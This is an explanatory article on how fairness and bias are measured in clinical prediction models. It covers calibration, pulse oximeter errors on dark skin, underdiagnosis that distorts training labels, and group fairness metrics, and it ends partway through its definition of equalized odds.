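# Fairness and bias in biomedical AI: how they are measured, and why a good score does not ensure equitable care

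## What do bias, fairness and equity mean when a model guides care?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will have a particular outcome, to help a clinician decide what to do. These models range from formulas with five inputs to neural networks that process whole scans. Research on fairness in biomedical AI examines whether such models work equally well, and lead to equally good care, for patients who differ in race, sex, age or income, which researchers call sensitive attributes.

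AI models are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI in 2025. Seven in ten used it to predict how inpatients would fare, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

### One patient, from record to outcome

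A surgeon planning to remove an ovarian tumor cannot be sure beforehand whether it is malignant, in which case the woman needs an advanced operation, or benign, in which case a conservative one is enough. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability of malignancy from information available before the operation, such as the woman's age and ultrasound findings.

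ADNEX's developers built it from the records of 5,909 earlier patients. Each record held a label, which is the outcome that a model learns to predict and that researchers later score it against. ADNEX's label is whether the tumor turned out to be malignant. This is about as accurate as medical labels get, and many are less so. When the outcome that matters is hard to record, developers may use a proxy label instead. The developers of one American care-management model, for example, used patients' costs to represent their illness.

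Suppose the model gives our patient a risk of 12%. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that nobody can measure risk in a single person. A model estimates it from what happened to other people with similar features, so the 12% is not a fact about her in the way her blood pressure is. The many possible definitions of "similar" can give the same woman very different risks. Her estimate therefore depends on group membership from the start, whether or not race or sex is among the inputs.

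To decide what to do about a risk of 12%, the surgeon needs a threshold, the estimated risk at or above which the model flags a patient. Clinicians often recommend 10% for ADNEX, a choice that reflects a judgment about harm. Among ten women who each have exactly a 10% risk, about one has cancer, so a surgeon who performs advanced operations at that level accepts up to nine unnecessary ones for each necessary one. In general, a threshold *t* means accepting (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per cancer found. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians in different countries thought reasonable ranged from 5%, which means accepting 19 false alarms per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting three for every two cancers. The same model would flag our patient at a threshold of 10% but not at 40%.

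After the operation her result falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Paulus and Kent give a small example with 100 patients, 20 of whom have the condition in question. Filled in, it looks like this:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 16 true positives | 16 false positives |
| Model does not flag the patient | 4 false negatives | 64 true negatives |

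Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 16 of 32, or 50%. These three percentages come from the same table but have different denominators, and much of the argument over fairness arises because people have different denominators in mind. For example, a patient with undiagnosed cancer depends on the model's sensitivity, while one who has just received a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value.

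Two further measures need no threshold. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In a later group of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, ADNEX scored 0.91. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the estimated risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

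The division destroys calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 women with an estimated risk of 10% should have cancer. A clinician who acts on the size of a risk needs calibration as well as good ranking.

The flag does not determine the care a patient receives, because the surgeon may overrule it, the patient may refuse the larger operation, or the nearest specialist center may be full. Even two women who have the same operation can recover very differently. The measures defined so far compare a model's output with a label, so they do not cover anything that happens after the flag.

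### Two meanings of bias

Suppose a model assigns a 10% risk of cancer to each of 200 women, 100 from each of two groups, and that 15 women in the first group and 5 in the second have cancer. Overall, 20 of the 200 women have cancer, exactly 10%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Yet it underestimates risk in the first group and overestimates it in the second. Statisticians call a consistent error like this bias. In everyday and political speech, bias means that a person or group is consistently disadvantaged. The glossary in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) lists the statistical and societal senses as separate entries. It does the same for "discrimination", which to a statistician means telling patients with a condition from patients without it (measured by the AUROC, where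 higher is better) and to nearly everyone else means prejudicial treatment.

Statistical and societal bias often occur together, but either can occur alone. The version of ADNEX with every risk divided by 100 has an enormous statistical bias, but it applies to every group. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) concludes that the AI field has no standard definition of "bias" and lists several. This version of ADNEX would be biased under a definition that covers any systematic gap between prediction and truth that might harm all or some patients, but not under one that covers only algorithms that compound existing inequities.

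The opposite case, societal bias without statistical error, is harder to recognize because it requires judging why groups differ. Some differences are useful to clinicians. Men have about twice women's risk of developing Parkinson's disease, according to research that Arias-Duart and colleagues cite, and the disease tends to progress faster in women. A model that ignored sex to treat everyone identically would tend to underestimate men's risk and overestimate women's, without benefiting either group.

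*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculator introduced in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who had previously had a cesarean could safely give birth vaginally. The calculator included race and ethnicity, and gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance of success. The likely reasons for the difference were income, education and type of insurance. Clinicians who relied on it disproportionately steered non-White women toward cesareans, which have a higher surgical risk and a slower recovery. Even if its estimates had matched the recorded success rates perfectly, and so had no statistical bias, the calculator would still have turned past disadvantage into a reason for offering worse care. Its developers removed race in 2021.

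In a dataset, the Parkinson's difference and the childbirth difference both appear as a group variable that improves the prediction. Telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data, and even then the distinction can be unclear. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) class sex as a biological variable but warn that in practice it also reflects the effects of gender, meaning how society treats men and women. They describe race as a social category that carries no biological information but often stands in for the consequences of racism.

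### Equality, equity and the WHO's definition

Equality means giving everyone the same treatment whatever their starting point. Equity, in the glossary by Matos and colleagues, means treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently, so that everyone attains their full potential. Equality and equity can conflict. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a score that helps decide who receives a liver transplant. One of its inputs is creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, so the same reading can mean worse kidney function in a woman. Because the score applied the same standard to both sexes, it underestimated women's illness and lowered their chances of a transplant.

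The most widely borrowed definition of health equity comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Health equity* defines equity as the absence of "unfair, avoidable or remediable" differences among groups, whether the groups are defined by wealth, sex, ethnicity or place of residence. Health equity exists when everyone can attain their full potential for health and well-being. This definition concerns people's health, and a prediction is at most one influence on health. WHO's *World report on social determinants of health equity, 2025* (2025) puts living conditions and access to power, money and resources ahead of both genes and health care as influences on health. A hospital model therefore could not produce health equity by itself, but it can make care more or less equitable, and it should be judged by that narrower standard.

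Measurement alone also cannot show that a difference is unfair. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes WHO staff, reserves "inequality" for a measured difference and "inequity" for a difference that is unfair, avoidable or remediable. In its example of an inequality, health service coverage is 20 percentage points higher in the richest group than in the poorest. To call this gap an inequity, a writer needs evidence of the cause (here, that richer people can afford more care) and a judgement that this cause is unfair, on which people with different values may disagree. The absence of a gap can also be inequitable when groups have different needs.

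### Where fairness fits, and how rarely anyone measures it

Fairness has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Liu and colleagues define AI fairness as the absence of AI bias, while Rountree and colleagues call fairness and bias closely related but distinct. Paulus and Kent use "bias" for flaws in data, sampling or design that make a model perform worse for some group, which matter for every kind of decision. In their view, fairness becomes an issue only when a score at one end of the scale is plainly better for the patient, so that the patient's interest and the decision-maker's can diverge. The woman with the ovarian tumor and her surgeon both want an accurate score, whether it is high or low. But a patient hoping for a donated organ or a place in a care program wants to rank high because there aren't enough for everyone, and a person whom doctors may commit to a hospital involuntarily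 wants to score low.

The distinction is useful, but it depends more on circumstances than on the model. If the specialist center can take only ten women this month, the ovarian score becomes a way to ration places, and the women on the list then have competing claims.

A fairness metric quantifies one idea of fairness, usually by comparing a measure such as sensitivity between groups. Matos and colleagues counted 63 such metrics in work relevant to clinical prediction. Despite this variety, reviews have found neither settled definitions nor regular use.

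Efird, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, collected 166 peer-reviewed articles on AI and health equity from searches run in January 2025. Only 22 of them (13%) defined health equity, mostly following the WHO's definition. Nearly two-thirds of the articles were commentaries, editorials or opinion pieces, where formal definitions are perhaps less expected, but all were specifically about equity. Efird and colleagues warn that when the term is left vague, resources may go mainly to the most advantaged group instead of the one with the greatest need. *Probing key informants' views of health equity* studied people involved in a WHO urban equity initiative and found that even they had no shared understanding of how inequality differs from inequity.

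The review by Liu and colleagues examined what fairness researchers measure in 467 studies published up to September 2024. Of these, 93% compared groups, mostly on measures of model performance such as sensitivity. Calibration, which our patient's surgeon relies on when reading a 12% risk, appeared in 14 papers. Fewer than five studies covered family medicine, where many people have most of their contact with a doctor. Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets, and clinicians took part in just 33. Every study used retrospective data, so none followed new patients from a model's estimate to the care they received.

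Rountree and colleagues reviewed influential prediction models in general, not just work by researchers who had set out to study fairness. They chose highly cited papers from prominent journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. They had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because fairness metrics were well known by the time researchers wrote them. None of the 45 papers evaluated a fairness metric. Comparing AUROCs between the sexes or between racial groups was fairly common, but few papers discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half their participants from one group, which makes it hard to check performance in the others. The search dates from November 2023. The TRIPOD+AI reporting guidelines, issued in 2024, recommend that developers address fairness, so newer papers may differ.

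More reporting would help, but fairness metrics compare only outputs and labels. As Matos and colleagues observe, they do not show how a model affects what happens to patients afterward. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that effect for UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. At a risk of 2% or more, it recommends taking a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable. A second estimate, which includes the urine results, guides the choice of antibiotics. After the developers replaced race with two clinical predictors, the gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children shrank significantly. Anderson and colleagues then estimated the value of the resulting decisions to each group. That gap also shrank, but by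 an amount they could not distinguish from chance (p = 0.44). They calculated these values with a decision model built on treatment costs, not from children's observed recoveries, so the result cannot show that the change made no difference to the children. It does show that a fairness metric can improve significantly without a clear gain for patients.

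## How do disparities get into clinical data?

When errors in patients' records differ between groups, the same errors can distort both a model and the fairness metric used to check it, so the model may still score well. These errors can arise from who reaches a hospital or joins a study, how a device or clinician measures them, who gets the test that leads to a diagnosis, how staff record the result, and which recorded item a developer chooses as the label.

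### Who is in the dataset

Some of the most lopsided samples are in genetics. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, counted the participants in genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's genomes to find variants linked to a disease. By April 2025, 87.0% of participants had European ancestry, compared with 9.0% of the world's population. People of African ancestry made up 15.5% of the population but 1.1% of participants. For the category that includes South Asians, the figures were 33.8% and 0.4%. (The total was about 1.83 billion participants, which must count many people once for every study that used their data.)

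Research on electronic health records is concentrated in a few countries. The US and the UK, with 5.1% of the world's population, accounted for roughly half of the 2024 publications that Wang and colleagues could assign to a region. Africa, with 18.6% of the population, accounted for 2.5%.

Developers usually fit a model by minimizing its total error over all the training records. A group that supplies 1% of the records contributes about 1% of that total, so a pattern found only in that group has little effect on the fitted model. The imbalance does little harm if the inputs relate to the disease in the same way in every group. If the relationship differs, as it does for creatinine in women and men, the model will fit the larger group better.

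*Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of problem selection bias and gives the example of a model meant to predict deaths from sepsis across the US but trained on patients from a single hospital. Selection bias can occur without anyone deliberately excluding patients. In the Spanish research program on aging that Arias-Duart and colleagues examined, most participants lived in cities because the hospitals running the studies were there. One study collected its data at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be richer or better insured.

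A sample can also mislead when the healthy participants differ from the sick ones in ways other than the disease. Among people without age-related conditions, the Spanish teams found younger people easier to recruit, so their healthy comparison groups were younger on average than the patients. A model trained on such data may learn to recognize old age instead of the disease. In the hearing-loss study, the comparison group also had more education, and more educated people often work in quieter places.

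### How patients are measured: the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Analyzing blood drawn from an artery is more accurate, but it is slower and more painful, so hospitals rely on oximeters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health services also gave them to patients at home.

The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood that is low in oxygen absorbs more red light than blood that is rich in it, and each heartbeat slightly changes how much light gets through. From these changes the device calculates a ratio:

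*R* = (Δ*T*red / *T*red) / (Δ*T*infrared / *T*infrared)

Here Δ*T* is the change in transmitted light over one pulse and *T* is the average amount transmitted. The device then converts *R* into a reading:

estimated saturation = *C*₁ − *C*₂ × *R*

The manufacturer sets the two constants by comparing *R* with arterial blood samples from volunteers.

Dividing each change by its average does not cancel out the effect of skin pigment, although it should cancel out anything that simply dims the light. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain why in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. The light-emitting diodes in commercial oximeters produce a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide. Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the red light that passes through dark skin has shifted toward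 longer wavelengths, where oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood look more alike. This makes *R* too small, and because the formula subtracts *R*, the reading is too high. About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration sample have light skin, so the constants suit light skin. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, supports part of this account by showing that pigmentation weakened the response of red-light absorption to changes in oxygen.

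Researchers had reported the problem with pulse oximeters by 1990, but it drew wide attention only after a 2020 hospital study by Sjoding and colleagues. The study looked at occult hypoxemia, in which arterial saturation is dangerously low (below 88%) but the oximeter reading looks acceptable. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that the rate was nearly three times as high in Black patients as in White patients. Benner and colleagues cite two later hospital studies. One found occult hypoxemia in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients, and the other found it in 7.9% and 2.9%.

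The average error behind these figures is surprisingly small. In pooled results from studies published between 2021 and 2023, oximeters overestimated saturation by 1.16 percentage points in Black patients and 0.44 in White patients. But individual readings scatter widely around those averages, with a standard deviation of 4.48 points for Black patients and 3.80 for White patients. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, Benner and colleagues calculate the chance that a patient with a given reading is in fact below 88%:

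probability = 1 − Φ((reading − 88 − average error) / standard deviation)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a reading of 94%, the probability is 14% for a Black patient and 7% for a White patient. The risk is twice as high for the Black patient, although the average errors differ by less than one point. The wider scatter in Black patients' readings contributes about as much to this gap as the difference in average error. If Black patients had the same average error as White patients but kept their own scatter, the probability would still be about 11%, so subtracting a fixed correction from their readings would close only about half of the gap.

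Many of these studies used race as a stand-in for skin color, which varies widely within any racial group. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, and compared 11,018 readings with oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin at the same true saturation.

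The service had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the device. The worst device therefore had a sensitivity of 38% for patients with darker skin and 73% for those with lighter skin. The false positive rate was also lower for darker skin, so the effect was much like setting a lower threshold for telling those patients to seek help. All the participants were critically ill and on ventilators, so the size of the error may differ in people with COVID-19 at home. Performance varied so much between devices that the choice of device mattered at least as much as skin tone.

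The error's effect on a model depends on how the model uses oxygen saturation. When saturation is an input, an inflated reading makes a patient look healthier and usually lowers the estimated risk. If developers also use the readings to define the label, for example by counting a patient as having respiratory failure when the reading drops below 90%, the model can look accurate because the same error affects both the prediction and the label it is checked against. The reading also affects which other data are collected. A reading of 95% gives a clinician little reason to draw arterial blood, so the record may never contain the measurement that would have revealed the error. Wang and colleagues also cite studies from the pandemic in which overestimated saturation delayed the recognition that Black and Hispanic patients needed treatment or a hospital bed.

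Oximeter error can distort severity scores for sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. Clinicians often count a breathing disturbance toward the score only if the oximeter records a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Azarbarzin and colleagues at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham tested this rule in two large groups of participants. Among disturbances identified from airflow, the proportion that met a 4% oxygen-drop criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. A score based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. In Black participants, that score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either.

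The pig experiment suggests that pigment may shrink the measured drops by weakening the oximeter's response to changes in oxygen, so that a real fall of 4% looks smaller. A constant error would not have this effect, because an oximeter that read two points too high all night would still register the full drop. A model trained on the oxygen-based scores would repeat the undercount for every patient it assessed.

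The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has recommended since 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Few appear to have documented it. Sleep Review reported on a study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, who searched FDA clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. (A manufacturer may have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary.)

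FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a January 2025 draft, recommends much more extensive testing. Each new device should be tested on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups, and the tests should collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings and blood measurements. The device's root-mean-square error, which combines average error and scatter, should be below 3%. The pooled hospital figures above give a root-mean-square error of 4.6 points for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients, although sick patients are harder to measure than healthy volunteers in a laboratory.

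FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters has moved slowly. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on an "Under Construction" list, below both priority lists. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing the guidance was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. It was therefore still a draft 21 months after publication, and even the final version will not bind manufacturers.

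### Who gets tested and diagnosed

Even an accurate test produces no data about patients who never receive it. Before a diagnosis can appear in the data, the patient has to see a clinician, who has to suspect the condition, order a test or ask the right questions, and enter the result. Developers often treat everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy, so a group that clinicians examine less will seem to have less disease than it does.

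*Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 attempts, published between 2019 and 2022, to reduce bias in primary care models. It describes a study of postpartum depression that used data from people enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. White women had higher recorded rates of postpartum depression than Black women and used mental health services more. Taken at face value, the records would justify giving Black women lower risk scores.

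The researchers then looked at population surveys, which can pick up symptoms in undiagnosed women. The comparison suggested that the higher recorded rate among White women might be due to differences in care. Clinicians may have assessed and screened Black women later or less often, and so detected fewer cases. If a health plan used the uncorrected scores to decide whom to contact, it would contact fewer Black women and find fewer cases among them, and the next model would be trained on the resulting records.

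The researchers compared training the model without the race variable with reweighing, which counts some records more heavily during training to weaken the statistical link between race and the label. Reweighing reduced the difference in risk scores more. Using it requires judging that the recorded difference is mostly false. The surveys gave some grounds for that judgment, but the records alone would not have. No weighting can identify the individual women whose depression went undiagnosed.

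### What is missing from the record

Even patients with a diagnosis can have less complete records than others. Someone who changes clinics, misses appointments or cannot afford follow-up visits has fewer test results and notes on record. Software commonly fills these gaps with a typical value or treats them as a "no", and either can make a sick patient look average.

Sasseville and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained two models on the records of children with asthma and compared the models' errors by family socioeconomic status. The study had 555 participants, according to Chen and colleagues. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate and the share of true cases that a model misses, was higher for children from poorer families. These children's records also lacked more information about asthma care and severity, and more of these children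 met the criteria for an asthma diagnosis but had not received one. Incomplete records are a plausible cause of the extra errors, but this comparison cannot prove it, because poorer children may also have asthma that is harder to predict.

Outcomes can be missing from clinical data, as well as inputs. Another study in the review by Sasseville and colleagues examined a model that predicted whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. A patient who lives far away may go to a different hospital the next time, and the first hospital's data will then show no return. Adding a variable for whether patients lived nearby did not significantly change the model's measured performance. This does not rule out bias, because the researchers measured performance against the same incomplete outcomes. They concluded that they could not determine from observed data alone whether this kind of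 bias was present.

Disparities can enter clinical data when a form's categories leave some people out. The Spanish hearing-loss study recorded participants' occupations using standard categories that did not include homemakers. Arias-Duart and colleagues report that when the team added the category, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. Noise at work is one cause of hearing loss, so the original categories had misdescribed a relevant exposure for these women.

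Some gaps are easier to fill. In one project, a program that extracted vital signs from clinicians' free-text notes reduced missing values by 31%. This method can recover a measurement only if somebody took it and wrote it in the notes.

### Which outcome becomes the label

Developers often choose the label that is easiest to obtain. The care-management model mentioned earlier predicted cost because insurers record it routinely, but patients who have trouble getting care can be very ill and cost little. Recorded diagnoses can also understate illness in these patients, although a diagnosis seems much closer to illness than cost is.

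In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease (a true prevalence of 20%). Half of each group has many symptoms and a true risk of 30%, and the other half has few symptoms and a true risk of 10%. Clinicians diagnose every case in group A but only half of the cases in group B, regardless of symptoms, and never diagnose a healthy patient with the disease. A developer then trains a model to predict the recorded diagnoses from symptoms and group.

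| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis | 200 | 100 |
| True risk with many symptoms | 30% | 30% |
| Model's estimate with many symptoms | 30% | 15% |
| True risk with few symptoms | 10% | 10% |
| Model's estimate with few symptoms | 10% | 5% |

Every estimate the model makes for group B is half of what it should be. Checking its calibration against the records, even separately in each group, would not reveal this, because the estimates match the recorded diagnoses. For example, the model estimates a probability of 15% for the 500 patients in group B with many symptoms, and 75 of them have a recorded diagnosis. With a threshold of 20%, the model would flag the 500 patients in group A who have many symptoms and nobody in group B.

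In general, when clinicians detect a fraction *d* of the true cases in a group and make no false diagnoses:

recorded risk = *d* × true risk

A condition's recorded rate is its prevalence multiplied by the share of cases detected. A recorded rate of 10% in group B could come from a prevalence of 20% with half of the cases detected, or from a prevalence of 10% with all of them detected. Only the first possibility calls for more testing in group B, but the data would look identical in both.

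Real underdiagnosis is less uniform. Clinicians may miss mild cases more often than severe ones, or miss a disease mainly in patients whose symptoms differ from the textbook description. The model would then also rank patients within group B in the wrong order, and doubling all their scores would not correct that order.

### Why deleting race does not remove it

A developer might respond by deleting the group variable from the example. If nothing else in the data reveals a patient's group, the model gives the same estimate to all 1,000 patients with many symptoms. That estimate is 22.5%, because 225 of them have a recorded diagnosis. Giving patients with the same symptoms the same score is an improvement, although the score is too low for everyone. But compared with the recorded rates of 30% and 15%, the model seems to underestimate risk in group A and overestimate it in group B. A developer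 who trusted the records and corrected this apparent error would return group B's estimate to 15%.

Deleting race from a dataset usually doesn't hide it, because other data reveal it. Home address, type of insurance and preferred language can all be related to race, and a model that combines them can reconstruct much of the deleted information. Medical images can reveal race too. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Body mass index and the distribution of diseases, which might have explained this result, predicted race far less well. The researchers could not identify which image features the networks used, so there was no obvious feature to delete.

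A network can infer race, so developers cannot assume that a model makes no use of race just because they never supplied it. But a model trained to find pneumonia may not infer race, and if it does, its errors may still have other causes.

A model can also treat groups differently without inferring which group a patient belongs to. A pulse oximeter neither records nor infers race, yet its readings are wrong more often for some patients. Deleting race from a dataset does not correct those readings, and it makes the disparity harder to notice. Whether to remove an explicit race term from a formula, as kidney and lung specialists have done, is a separate question, because the term itself changes the result.

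### What more data can and cannot fix

Larger and more varied samples help when the data are accurate but too few. Sasseville and colleagues mention a lung disease model that performed better after researchers made its training data more diverse. Extra patients also let researchers check how well a model works in a small group. If a group includes 20 people with a condition and the model flags 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If it flags 1,600 out of 2,000, the interval narrows to between 78% and 82%. The patients sampled must still resemble those the model will serve, because a large sample from one hospital gives precise estimates mainly for that hospital's patients.

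More data of the same kind cannot correct a consistent error. If group B had a million patients and clinicians still missed half of the cases, the estimate for patients with many symptoms would become more precise but stay at about 15%.

Benner and colleagues argue that calibrating oximeters on more dark-skinned volunteers would only change whose readings are wrong. If most volunteers had dark skin, the calibration constants would suit dark skin, and people with light skin would get falsely low readings and more false alarms. Testing a finished device on a varied group of volunteers, as the FDA draft recommends, is still valuable because it shows how large the error is and for whom.

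Removing the error requires a different instrument. Benner and colleagues propose light sources with a single wavelength, such as lasers, so that melanin has no band of wavelengths to shift. They estimate that this would reduce occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. To get these figures, they drew a straight line through two averages, one for each group, and extended it to skin with no melanin, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The idea has some clinical support. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, readings from a prototype hardly differed between people with dark and light skin, while readings from conventional oximeters diverged as oxygen fell. The prototype does not yet have FDA approval.

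The equivalent remedy for a faulty label is to measure the outcome another way, and a few hundred people can be enough. If researchers properly tested 400 randomly chosen patients from a large group B, they would expect to find about 80 cases. That would give a prevalence of 20%, with a confidence interval of roughly 16% to 24%, enough to show that the recorded 10% is far too low.

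## How are a model's decisions, errors and risk estimates compared between groups?

Even when every label is correct, a model can look fair by one comparison and unfair by another. In a new example, groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. The condition affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and no diagnoses were missed. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who have the condition and 10% of those who do not.

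| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 100 |
| True positives | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives | 720 | 810 |
| Share flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The error rates are the same in both groups. However, two-thirds of the flagged patients in group A have the condition, compared with fewer than half in group B, and group A gets 70 more referrals. Each of these comparisons is based on a different share of patients, and each share corresponds to a fairness metric. In the formulas below, P(flag | A) means the probability that the model flags a patient in group A.

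### Who gets flagged

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

The example fails because the shares are 24% and 17%. Some researchers divide the smaller share by the larger, which gives 0.71 here, and treat anything below 0.8 as a warning. The cutoff comes from a "four-fifths rule" often associated with US discrimination law, although Matos and colleagues caution that it does not capture what the law requires.

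Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that a benefit or burden should fall on groups in proportion to their size, regardless of recorded need. Its formula contains no label, so a faulty label cannot distort it. This makes it useful when recorded need differs between two groups but there is outside evidence that their needs are similar, as in the study of postpartum depression among women on Medicaid. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric of this kind might have exposed the problem with the care-management model trained on costs before anyone deployed it.

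Demographic parity suits few diagnostic decisions, because many diseases really are more common in some groups. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, cite multiple sclerosis, which affects more women than men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections that also apply outside medicine. First, demographic parity can hold when a model selects people accurately in one group and poorly in the other. In the example, a developer could reach 24% in both groups by flagging 70 more patients in group B at random. Only 20 of the 830 unflagged patients in that group have the condition, so this would find about two more cases and cause about 68 false alarms. Second, a perfect model would fail demographic parity, because it would flag exactly the patients with the condition, who make up 20% of one group and 10% of the other.

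Leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model does not ensure demographic parity and can widen the gap between groups. Matos and colleagues describe a study of nearly 40,000 glaucoma patients in which researchers predicted who would need surgery within 12 months. On a scale where 0 means the model flags both sexes equally often, the model without sensitive attributes scored 0.134 and the model with them scored 0.038.

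Conditional statistical parity allows for legitimate reasons why groups differ. It requires equal shares only among patients who are alike in some factor *Z*, such as age or another illness:

P(flag | *Z* = *z*, A) = P(flag | *Z* = *z*, B), for every value *z*

Suppose that 40% of group A and 20% of group B have diabetes, and that in both groups the model flags 45% of the people with diabetes and 10% of the people without it. For every 1,000 people in each group, the model flags 180 + 60 = 240 in group A and 90 + 80 = 170 in group B, the same totals as before. Conditional statistical parity holds exactly, and the difference in diabetes rates explains the whole gap between 24% and 17%.

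The moral idea is that people in the same relevant circumstances should get the same decision, so the metric depends on which circumstances count as relevant. Diabetes is a reasonable choice if it raises the risk of the condition. The number of past hospital visits is a poor choice, because a group with little access to care has fewer visits, and conditioning on them would hide the disadvantage that the metric is meant to detect. Even a diabetes diagnosis is questionable if clinicians test one group less.

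Matos and colleagues see a use for this metric even when the labels are good. Their example is a model that helps decide who should have a prostate biopsy, a test that reliably shows whether a man has cancer. If the model recommends biopsy more often in one group, known risk factors should explain the difference. If they don't, researchers may have overlooked a risk factor or drawn an unrepresentative sample.

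### Who bears the errors

Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in each group:

P(flag | has the condition, A) = P(flag | has the condition, B)

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity with loans in mind. They proposed that people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. In medicine, this means that people who are ill should have an equal chance of having their illness detected. Equal opportunity therefore suits screening and triage, where a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm. But a model can satisfy it by flagging everybody, which gives a sensitivity of 100% in both groups, so evaluators also need to check false positives.

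Equalized odds adds that check. It requires equal sensitivity and also an equal false positive rate:

P(flag | does not have the condition, A) = P(flag | does not have the condition, B)

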